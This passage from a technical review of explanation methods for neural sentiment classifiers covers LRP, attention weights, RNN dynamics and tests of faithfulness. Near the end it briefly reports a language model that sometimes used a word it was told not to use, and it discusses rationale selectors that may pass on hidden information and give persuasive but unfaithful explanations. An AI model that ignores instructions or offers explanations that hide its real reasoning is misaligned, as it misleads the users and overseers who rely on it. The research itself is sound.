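The reversal and shift models start from people's rating of the phrase without its negator. The recursive network, which Socher and colleagues introduced along with the treebank, combines word vectors along the parse tree and isn't given that rating. Its error is still about a fifth smaller than the best shift model's, so a negator's effect seems to depend on what the phrase means as well as how positive it is. Four of the five most frequent negators also shifted positive and negative phrases by significantly different amounts, an asymmetry similar to one Socher and colleagues had found.

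In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) collected finer ratings for 3,207 words and short phrases. They showed people four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the proportion of times people chose it as most positive minus the proportion they chose it as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. People can perceive differences as small as about 0.07. The table shows the average change in score when a modifier precedes a word.

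| Modifier | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Negators | −0.926 | +0.791 |
| Modals, such as "might" | −0.317 | +0.238 |
| Degree adverbs, change in either direction | 0.201 | 0.166 |

Degree adverbs include "fairly" and "less" as well as intensifiers such as "very". Their effect is small, and in more than a third of the phrases it was too small for people to notice. "Highly" was the only intensifier that consistently made positive words significantly more positive.

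Individual words vary widely around the averages. "Good" scores 0.556 and "never good" scores −0.542, which is almost an exact reversal. "Easy" is about as positive as "good", but "never easy" scores only −0.112. "Never better" is praise and scores 0.666, higher than "better" at 0.486. Researchers therefore can't check a heat map against a single correct sentiment for "never".

### What the sentiment LSTM learned

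If "never" has little effect on a network's output, a faithful method should give it little relevance, even if the heat map looks odd. A negator's effect should therefore appear in the relevance scores only if it appears in the model's outputs.

Arras and colleagues measured the effects of negation and intensification in the sentiment LSTM in 2019 while preparing a set of heat maps. They selected the 50 words the model most confidently classified as positive and the 50 it most confidently classified as negative. They combined these with 8 negators and 29 intensifiers that the model classified as neutral on their own, then ran the model on the two-word phrases.

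| Phrase | Class the model predicted |
|---|---|
| Negator + positive word | 60% negative, 26% neutral, 14% positive |
| Negator + negative word | 81% negative, 18% very negative, 1% neutral |
| Intensifier + positive word | 29% very positive, 71% positive |
| Intensifier + negative word | 24% very negative, 76% negative |

The LSTM usually handled negation correctly for positive words but almost never for negative ones. In 18% of cases, negating a negative word even made the LSTM's prediction more negative, as if the negator were another negative word. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, by contrast, all 71 negated negative words became noticeably less negative.

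This helps to explain the error on "it never fails to engage us". When Arras and colleagues tried parts of the sentence, the model classified "engages us" as positive, "never engages us" as negative, and both "fails to engage us" and "never fails to engage us" as very negative. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the effect of "never". The results for two-word phrases point to a more general fault, since negators hardly ever cancel negative words in this model. A user who concluded from the heat map that "fails" had outweighed "never" would be roughly right, but the model's outputs alone support this conclusion.

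The model handles negation inconsistently even with positive expressions. It classified "neither a must-see film" as very negative but "never a must-see film" as very positive. The model may therefore handle one negation correctly and still fail on another.

Predicted classes are also a coarse measure, because "never bad" could be much less negative than "bad" and still be classed as "negative". Zhu and colleagues used a finer measure for their recursive network. They multiplied the probabilities of the five classes, from very negative to very positive, by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and added the results. A phrase with a 50% probability each of "very negative" and "negative" gets 0.2. Applying this to the LSTM's outputs for "bad" and "never bad" would show how much "never" shifts the sentiment, on the same scale as the human ratings.

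### Five ways to explain "not good"

Suppose a researcher knows exactly what a model does with "not". In the following made-up model, $g$ is 1 if the word "good" is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise.

$$f(g,n) = g(1-2n)$$

The output is 1 for "good", −1 for "not good" and 0 for "not" alone. For "not good", the methods give these scores:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Interaction | What the scores measure |
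|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −1 | −2 | – | Change in output if the word were missing |
| Gradient × Input | −1 | −2 | – | Slope at the current input, times the input |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | 0 | −1 | – | A division of the output that averages over paths or orders |
| LRP, with the bracket as a gate | −1 | 0 | – | Which word supplied the content, after gating |
| CD-style split | +1 | 0 | −2 | What each word adds alone, and what they add only together |

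Removing "good" would raise the output from −1 to 0, and removing "not" would raise it to 1. Occlusion therefore gives "good" a score of −1 and "not" a score of −2. These add up to −3, although the output is only −1, because each score includes the joint effect of the two words. Gradient × Input gives the same scores here because the function is linear in each variable separately.

Shapley values average each word's effect over both orders of adding the words. If "good" comes first, it adds 1 and "not" then subtracts 2. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing and "good" then subtracts 1. The average is 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". Integrated gradients gives the same scores, since the slope for "good" falls from 1 to −1 along the path from zero and averages 0. The model uses "good", but the word's positive effect in one order cancels its negative effect in the other.

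The LRP rule that gives gates no relevance assigns the whole output, $g(1 - 2n)$, to "good", because "good" supplies the content $g$ that the bracket multiplies. "Not" receives no relevance, even though it determines the sign. A CD-style split expands the product to $g - 2gn$, then assigns the first term to "good" and the second to "not" and "good" jointly.

Each of these scores correctly measures what its method defines, but no pair of word scores can describe the whole function. Suppose we predict the output for any combination of the words by adding their scores. To match the output for each word alone, "good" must score 1 and "not" must score 0. Their sum is 1, but the model's output for "not good" is −1. The difference of −2 is the interaction between the words, and a heat map can show it only by adding it to one word's score or dividing it between them.

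People would probably prefer +1 for "good" and −2 for "not", which keeps the usual meaning of "good" and attributes the change to "not". These scores have the right total, but they are also the exact word contributions in a model that computes $g - 2n$ and doesn't handle negation. If "bad" sets $g$ to −1, this additive model outputs −3 for "not bad", whereas the original model outputs +1. The heat map that looks best for "not good" therefore can't show whether a model handles negation.

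Comparing "not good" with "not bad" distinguishes the two models. In the additive model, "not" contributes −2 to both phrases, but in the original model its occlusion score changes from −2 in "not good" to +2 in "not bad".

The bracket is not a real LSTM gate, because it equals −1 when "not" is present. A sigmoid gate stays between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a signal but not reverse it. An LSTM could approximate the function with two memory units. One would store $g$ through a gate that closes after "not", and the other would store $-g$ through a gate that opens after "not":

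$$g(1-n) + (-g)n = g(1-2n)$$

LRP would still give "not" no relevance in this network. But an LSTM could also store "not" in its hidden state and use it to change the candidate that "good" produces, and "not" would then receive relevance. Two networks with the same outputs could therefore get different LRP scores. This is appropriate if the scores should reflect how a network computes its output, but it means the outputs alone can't determine the right LRP score for "not".

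Intensifiers provide a weaker test than negation. If "very" doubles the sentiment, the model is $g(1+v)$ and its output for "very good" is 2. Occlusion scores "good" as 2 and "very" as 1, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and 0.5, and the gate rule gives 2 and 0. None of these scores is negative, so a method is unlikely to get the signs wrong.

### The averaged heat maps

Arras and colleagues computed LRP scores for the sentiment LSTM's predicted class, using the rule that gives gates no relevance, and averaged them over many short phrases. In the table, "not", "very", "good" and "bad" each stand for a group of similar words.

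| Phrase | Target class | "not" | "very" | "good" or "bad" | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | 2.5 | – | −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | – | 1.1 | 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | – | 0.8 | 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | 2.74 | −0.34 | −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the negator counted for the class "negative" and the positive word counted against it. This is the pattern people would probably prefer, +1 for "good" and −2 for "not", with the signs reversed because the scores explain the negative class. Intensifiers got the same sign as the word they modified but about a fifth to a quarter of its score.

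These averages include only phrases on which the LSTM behaved as expected. Arras and colleagues kept the negators that made at least 40% of the positive words negative, and then averaged only the phrases that the model classified as negative. Five negators qualified ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor"), and 213 of their 250 combinations with 50 positive words were averaged. "Not" did not qualify, and combinations like "nobody good" are hardly ordinary English.

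Arras and colleagues left out negated negative words because the LSTM usually ignored the negation. This choice keeps the classifier's mistakes out of the heat maps, but it also removes the cases where plausibility and faithfulness would differ most. On those phrases, a faithful method should not show the negator making "bad" positive, while a method that merely matched human expectations would.

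The expected pattern is based on intuition. Arras and colleagues consider the scores reasonable because the negator is responsible for the negative prediction. But in the made-up model, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gate rule all gave different patterns, and none misdescribed the function. The averages also cannot show whether LRP is better than these methods, because the experiment included only LRP. CD's negation experiment measured the interaction separately, so it did not have to assign the joint effect to a word, but its criterion for success was also the expected direction.

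Since this version of LRP gives gates no relevance, the negator's average score of 2.5 must have come through the content it added to memory or through its influence on later candidates. If the scores are accurate, the LSTM does not negate positive words through gates alone.

Some whole-sentence heat maps that Arras and colleagues published in 2017 are more informative about negation. With "very negative" as the target class, the negators before "waste" and "horrible" got negative scores, while those before "worth", "funny" and "good" got positive scores. An additive model would not produce this change of sign. The result seems to conflict with the LSTM's failure on negated negative words, but a negator could lower the score for "very negative" and still leave the phrase in the class "negative". Running the model on "don't waste your money" with and without the negator would show whether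 that happens. These few examples can't show how regularly the sign changes.

### How recurrent networks add up sentiment

Researchers can also study negation by looking at a network's hidden states. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues did this for four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained each kind on three datasets, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

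"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" reports about 500 approximate fixed points in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. These are hidden states that barely change when the input is zero. They lay close to a single line, and the position along it corresponded to the prediction. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position was therefore a running total of the sentiment. The paper reports similar lines for every architecture and dataset tested.

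Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes each step:

$$\Delta h_t = J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from the fixed point. The matrix $J_{\text{inp}}$ describes how strongly the current word moves the state, and $J_{\text{rec}}$ describes how much of an earlier movement remains. A word that comes $k$ steps before the end contributes $(J_{\text{rec}})^k J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$ to the final state, and the contributions of all the words add up. If the network did only this, a single score per word would be enough.

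Word order matters to recurrent sentiment models. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%, to near the accuracy of a model that ignores word order.

### How modifiers change the next words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first studied an artificial language in which they knew the effect of every word. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. GRUs trained on this language also kept a running total along a line. Both modifiers pushed the hidden state off the line, for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". Removing the component of the state most closely linked to a modifier destroyed that modifier's effect.

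Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not know in advance which words acted as modifiers in the GRU trained on real reviews, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J_{\text{inp}}$, the network's sensitivity to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot, as did "zero" and "five", which matter when they come before "stars".

These words again pushed the state off the line. Two principal components explained 96.2% of the variance in the states that followed these words, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. The effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made these components perpendicular to the line, so the components exclude any direct effect a modifier might also have on the running total.

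They then approximated the effect of a word $x$ on the prediction after a modifier:

$$w^\top J_{\text{inp}}(h^*)\,x + \sum_{p}\big[(h^{\text{mod}}-h^*)^\top m_p\big]\, w^\top A_p\, x$$

The first term is the word's usual effect, measured from a state $h^*$ on the line. Each further term multiplies the bracket, which measures how far the modifier pushed the state in direction $m_p$, by $w^\top A_p\,x$, which measures how much such a push changes this word's effect. With three of these further terms, the approximation explained 98% of the variation in the network's sensitivity after modifiers. Like $g - 2gn$ in the made-up model, it consists of a usual effect plus products of quantities that depend on the two words.

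In this GRU, "not" made positive words less positive and negative words less negative. Unlike the sentiment LSTM, the GRU had learned both effects. It was also trained on far more text, since the Yelp dataset contains hundreds of thousands of full reviews.

To test whether the network depends on these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier components, three this time, from the hidden state after every word. The GRU then responded in nearly the same way to "This movie is awesome. I like it" and to versions with negators or intensifiers. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

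This intervention is better evidence about negation than a heat map because it removed the effect of modifiers while leaving the running total intact. It also suggests that a full explanation of "not good" for this GRU should include the usual positive effect of "good", any direct effect of "not", and a joint effect.

The same intervention could test relevance scores. A researcher could score "not good" normally, then again with the modifier components removed. If a method's scores reflect the mechanism, the joint effect should disappear from them and "good" should return to its usual score.

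Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model, so that each of 400 modifiers could change the weights of later words, with an effect that fades over time.

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With modifiers that rescale the usual word weights | 94.76% |
| With separate weights for modified words | 95.40% |
| With extra effects at the beginning and end of the review | 95.63% |
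| GRU | 95.84% |

The full version recovers 2.06 of the GRU's 2.27-point advantage over the bag of words, or about 90%. On IMDB, where the best network was an LSTM with 91.59% accuracy, it recovers only about 60% of the LSTM's advantage. Two models can have similar accuracy without computing their predictions the same way, so this is weaker evidence than the results of removing the modifier components.

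Plain word weights already classify almost 94% of the Yelp reviews correctly, so a deletion test on such data mostly checks whether a method can find positive and negative words. A method could do well on this test while badly misrepresenting negation.

### Why relevance gathers late in sentences

Most of the LRP relevance in long test sentences fell in the second half. This may be because reviewers put their judgement last, as Arras and colleagues guessed, or because the left-to-right LSTM retains less information about the early words.

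The running total is evidence against fading memory as the main cause. In the Yelp LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, movements along the line decayed with a time constant of around 1,000 words. At that rate, about 98% of a word's lasting effect would remain after 20 more words.

An LSTM can retain early information even when its forget gates are below 1, because the hidden state feeds into the next candidate and the network can write back what a gate removes. For example, if a cell holds 1.0 and the forget gate is 0.9, a new contribution of 0.1 restores the original value. The simplified LSTM in which early contributions shrink by the product of the forget gates has no such feedback, so it may forget much more than a real network does.

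However, a word also has a temporary effect. In the GRU of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, a word's influence on the prediction was largest at first and took about 50 words to settle at its lasting value. Roughly the last 20 words of a review therefore counted for more than those in the middle. Half of the treebank's test sentences have fewer than 19 words, so if the sentiment LSTM behaves similarly, the temporary effect could span a whole sentence, and later words could still count for more than earlier ones.

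The GRU also emphasised the first words of a review, because its learned initial state acted like an intensifier. Removing this emphasis lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points. Adding 50 padding tokens to the end of each review, so that the temporary effects could fade, lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points. The sentiment LSTM may not emphasise the first words in this way, because it starts from a hidden state of zero.

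If the bidirectional sentiment LSTM favours recently read words, its left-to-right LSTM should give more relevance to the end of the sentence, and its right-to-left LSTM to the beginning. Arras and colleagues found this pattern for "neutral", where the two preferences nearly balanced. For the other classes, total relevance was higher towards the end. A preference for recent words could explain this only if the left-to-right LSTM had more influence on those classes. This result makes a real difference between the beginnings and ends of reviews more likely, but it doesn't confirm the guess about final judgements.

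The two directions may work differently, though. The left-to-right LSTM processes "not" before "good" and can adjust its state before the next word, while the right-to-left LSTM processes "good" first and has to revise its stored state. Arras and colleagues were surprised to find that relevance was spread more smoothly in the left-to-right LSTM, since nothing in the architecture distinguishes the two reading orders. English word order might explain the difference.

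The explanation method could contribute too. Negators and intensifiers usually come before the words they modify, so a rule that assigns the combined effect of both words to the modified word shifts some relevance to later in the sentence.

An experiment could separate these causes by joining a descriptive sentence and a judgement in both orders and comparing the relevance scores. If the relevance moved with the judgement, the content of reviews would explain most of the pattern. If it stayed at the end, one could replace the judgement with a neutral sentence in each position and compare the changes in the class score. A larger change at the end would mean that the network itself gives later words more weight, while equal changes would suggest that the explanation method produces the pattern.

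## Why a convincing explanation may not be a faithful one

Most people judge a heat map by whether it makes sense. That depends on both how sensible the classifier's evidence was and how accurately the scores describe that evidence, and people can't separate the two just by looking at the heat map.

### One review, two classifiers and two heat maps

Suppose two classifiers both label "a disappointing sequel" as negative. One relies on "disappointing", while the other relies on "sequel" because it has learned that sequels tend to get bad reviews.

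| | Good model: relies on "disappointing" | Bad model: relies on "sequel" |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map highlights "disappointing" | Faithful, and looks right | Unfaithful, but looks right and hides the fault |
| Heat map highlights "sequel" | Unfaithful, and suggests a fault that isn't there | Faithful, but looks wrong because the model is wrong |

The top right cell is the most dangerous because the prediction is correct and the heat map is sensible, so nobody has a reason to investigate. In the bottom row, a user at least notices something odd, but may blame the wrong thing.

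Changing the review can distinguish the classifiers without a heat map. The one that relies on "sequel" should still lean negative when given "a delightful sequel".

### Checking the model behind "it never fails to engage us"

Arras and colleagues did something similar with the sentence their LSTM misclassified. They concluded from the heat map that the classifier had not taken "never" into account. But the relevance scores could have been at fault instead, so the classifications of the shortened versions are better evidence.

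The word "never" changed the model's prediction for "engages us" but did not correct its prediction for the full sentence. These results don't depend on the relevance scores, so they show that the model is at fault but not that the scores are accurate. An unfaithful method could also have given "never" a low score.

The idea that "fails" overshadowed "never" is still a conjecture. The LSTM may instead be unable to cancel any negative word, strong or weak. The two-word phrases can't distinguish between these explanations because their negative words were all strong. A better test would use weaker verbs, as in "it never struggles to engage us". If overshadowing is the cause, "never" should start to change the prediction once the verb is weak enough.

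The LSTM also misclassified a sentence about taking a film off "your must-see list" as very positive. It gave "a must-see film" the same class, so the words before "must-see" apparently had little effect on the classification.

### Randomising the network's weights

If a method produces much the same heat map for a trained network and one with random weights, the heat map can't reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test explanations of image classifiers. They replaced the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also compared heat maps from normally trained networks with those from networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training examples.

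Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. For Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but only if the scores kept their signs. Without signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

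The outline remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. A black pixel has a value of 0, so its score is 0 whatever its gradient is. A white digit therefore stands out from a black background even if the gradients are noise.

Unlike an image, a word embedding has no outline to preserve. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the randomisation test on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity between the new and the original integrated gradients was close to zero. They attribute the difference from images to the sum over embedding dimensions, in which positive and negative terms tend to cancel. Their sample was small, with some comparisons covering only ten inputs, but the result suggests that the failures on images don't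 carry over directly to word scores.

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output when the input changes slightly. For BERT, it stayed close to zero even with random weights. This makes sense because a randomised network still computes something and scores can describe that computation accurately, so an explanation can be faithful to a useless model.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Plain gradients pass it, but squared gradients did worse than random deletion on the sentences that the sentiment LSTM misclassified. Failing it may not prove a method unfaithful either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from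 a random network's. An image with a single object is a poor test because the maps of trained and random networks may both highlight that object.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) applies a milder version of the test to transformers, comparing two trained networks that differ only in their initial weights. In a related experiment on IMDB reviews, *More Than Words* (2021) found that two such BERT models had the same top quarter of sentences, ranked by SHAP scores, in 53% of cases. The mismatch in the other 47% is hard to interpret, because the scores may be unstable, or one network may really rely on the sentence with "gorgeous" and the other on the sentence with "charming".

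### What an attention weight measures

Attention weights are the best-known case of a convincing explanation whose faithfulness researchers dispute. Many recurrent classifiers have an attention layer that combines the hidden states from all positions, instead of using only the last one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe a common version:

$$
u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t^\top q)}{\sum_s \exp(u_s^\top q)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t
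$$

The model learns $W$, $b$ and $q$ during training. The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to draw as a heat map, and the model uses them to compute its prediction.

Attention weights differ from relevance scores because they apply to hidden states, each of which may contain information from the whole sentence, and because they have no sign and no target class. If a linear layer with weights $w$ follows, position $t$ contributes $\alpha_t w^\top h_t$ to the class score. A position with an attention weight of 0.5 therefore contributes nothing if $w^\top h_t = 0$, while one with an attention weight of 0.1 contributes −2 if $w^\top h_t = -20$.

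### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested bidirectional LSTMs with attention on a range of tasks, including two-class versions of SST and IMDB.

One study used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, to measure how well attention agreed with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. For comparison, it also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about other words.

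| Comparison | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention and gradients | 0.38–0.40 | 0.37 |
| LSTM, attention and leave-one-out | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Separate words, attention and gradients | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 |

A τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, that nobody knows how high the correlation should be, and that irrelevant words add noise to τ. But noise alone would not explain why the correlation was so much higher without the LSTM, or why gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

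In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative IMDB review, the LSTM put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 for "positive". They used an optimisation procedure to find weights that ignored "waste" and emphasised "was", and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they often found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

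Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a review has three positions whose hidden states would individually give class scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weighted average lies between −4.7 and −4.5, so the probability of "positive" stays between 0.009 and 0.011 whatever the attention weights are. The word "waste" might still matter a great deal, because the LSTM may have carried its effect into all three states. So the experiment undermines attention as an explanation but doesn't show that the highlighted word was unimportant.

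### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so a search that can freely set 179 weights for a single output is bound to find alternative weights. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights.

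"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the LSTMs needed attention by training versions with equal weights at every position. The F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The paper treats SST as a borderline case for the debate, since attention can hardly explain the predictions of a model that does almost as well without it. However, eight SST models trained from different random starting points produced fairly similar attention weights, so the weights are not arbitrary.

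Next, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using attention as differently as possible. The loss for each review was

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)
$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second difference counts. On SST, one such network had an F1 score of 0.823 and very different attention, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.514 out of a possible 0.69. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.036 on average, hardly more than the 0.032 for a network trained only to imitate them. On IMDB, a divergence of 0.405 cost almost nothing, but pushing it to the maximum lowered F1 from 0.906 to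 0.885.

These results largely support Jain and Wallace on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence for attention comes mainly from another test, in which they used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
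| Learned by the simple model | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different attention | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned on its own, although the margin on SST is small. It performed much worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter.

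But this test measures whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, not whether the LSTM used those words. An edge detector did well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test for the same reason. The alternative weights did poorly, but they could still accurately reflect how the other network combined its hidden states. That network may have stored the sentiment at the positions of words like "was", which would make its weights useless to a model that receives only the words themselves.

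Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their findings should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They maintain that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, and that this explanation isn't false just because another exists.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith set some attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They used Yahoo questions sorted by topic and reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, with five or ten classes. Because the text stays intact, their test avoids the broken sentences that deleting words can produce, though the new averages of hidden states may still be unusual. The test is also lenient, because attention only has to identify which hidden states matter to the final layer, not which of the original words matter.

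Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in most cases it didn't change the predicted class, even in models whose final attention layer combined ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith also kept removing weights until the class changed. This often took fewer removals when they ranked the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight than when they ranked them by size. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the size ranking did.

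Models with recurrent encoders kept their predictions until a surprisingly large share of the attention weights had been removed. Models whose hidden states covered only a few neighbouring words changed their predictions sooner, and models with no encoder changed theirs sooner still. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions. This fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found when words were processed separately, and the low attention on the articles in Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews.

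Attention weights in recurrent sentiment models beat random scores in several deletion tests, so they carry some information. But they are a poor substitute for word-level relevance scores, because the LSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer assigns its weights.

More recent work on transformers also treats attention as indirect evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by intervening in the network. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. A heat map of these weights would not have shown whether the model had obeyed.

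### Agreement with words that people marked

Explanations are also commonly compared with the words that people marked as the reason for a label. Suppose raters mark "never fails to engage" as the reason why the misread sentence is positive, and a method highlights "fails" and "engage". Both words are among the four marked, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. To reach 1, the method would also have to highlight "never" and "to", although "never" did nothing to correct the LSTM's prediction. The score also ignores which label the words support. People marked them as evidence for "positive", while the LSTM predicted "very negative".

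Agreement of this kind measures plausibility, which can be a legitimate goal. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that similarity to human choices may be desirable for some uses even if the explanation doesn't match the network's reasoning. Someone who wants a short extract to justify a rating may not care how the classifier reached it. Human marks can also be used to test the model if there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful. In that case, a mismatch between the marks and the explanation suggests that the model relies on a shortcut.

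Agreement with people has little support as a test of faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues measured both properties on the same explanations. They also measured human agreement for randomly initialised models, a useful baseline because any agreement there can't come from training. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that reprints the study's discussion, reports that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily have high human agreement, or the reverse. The faithfulness scores came from a deletion test, which has its own problems, so part of the mismatch may be due to the measure. Shanklin and colleagues' proof that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree is another reason to doubt the test, since human agreement can't match both when they rank two explanations in opposite orders.

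Several recent studies assess plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) assumes that passages marked by medical experts are plausible, then tests whether they are faithful to a cancer-report classifier. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, compares attention weights with the proportion of raters who marked each word, and uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to assess faithfulness. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), highly informative human-marked passages were not likely to help models classify a text correctly. The sufficiency scores instead reflected interference from the unmarked words, so a model may be responding to text that people considered irrelevant.

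Training can also make an explanation agree with people. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention weights to match words that at least half of the raters marked, and evaluates both plausibility and faithfulness. After such training, high agreement is only evidence that the training worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter's SST networks learned very different attention weights with almost no effect on their predictions. A network could presumably also learn to put its attention on human-marked words while still using other evidence.

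### Persuading users and informing them

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that pursuing plausibility for its own sake is an ethical problem. Users want to understand a decision, but an explanation optimised for plausibility serves to persuade them that it is right. When the model is wrong, such an explanation makes the error harder to find.

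A model in two parts can give a convincing explanation that isn't faithful. A selector chooses words from a review, and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Many researchers call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. But a selector trained on human-marked examples may learn to pick words that people would accept as reasons. Given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," the selector may in effect classify it as negative because of "Iran", but pass on "disappointed" because people prefer that kind of reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then change the prediction, although the highlighted word suggests that the model only misread the reviewer's disappointment.

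The example is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that selectors can pass on hidden information. Another network, given only the positions of the selected words, predicted the decisions of three such models on SST-2 with 52% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They caution that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions.

The same paper argues that faithfulness alone is not enough. The selected words were the predictor's only input, so the explanation was accurate in a narrow sense, but users would take it to mean something else. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations that are faithful and that mean what users naturally take them to mean. Sun likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary. On this view, users' needs should influence what an explanation describes and how it is presented, but not whether it is true.

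One alternative is to classify the full review first and then choose words that lead the model to the same class on their own. These words are meant only as supporting evidence, and users can treat them that way. However, "disappointed" might pass this check even if "Iran" had decided the original prediction. The model must also handle partial sentences, so fine-tuning includes randomly masked text.

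User studies can show whether people understand an explanation, but they don't settle whether it is faithful. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) rejects attention after experiments on how well it helped people understand models. Those results are a good reason not to show people attention weights, but Jain and Wallace's objection is a different one. Even an arbitrary heat map can help users if its appearance happens to correlate with the model's accuracy, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random words and punctuation showed.

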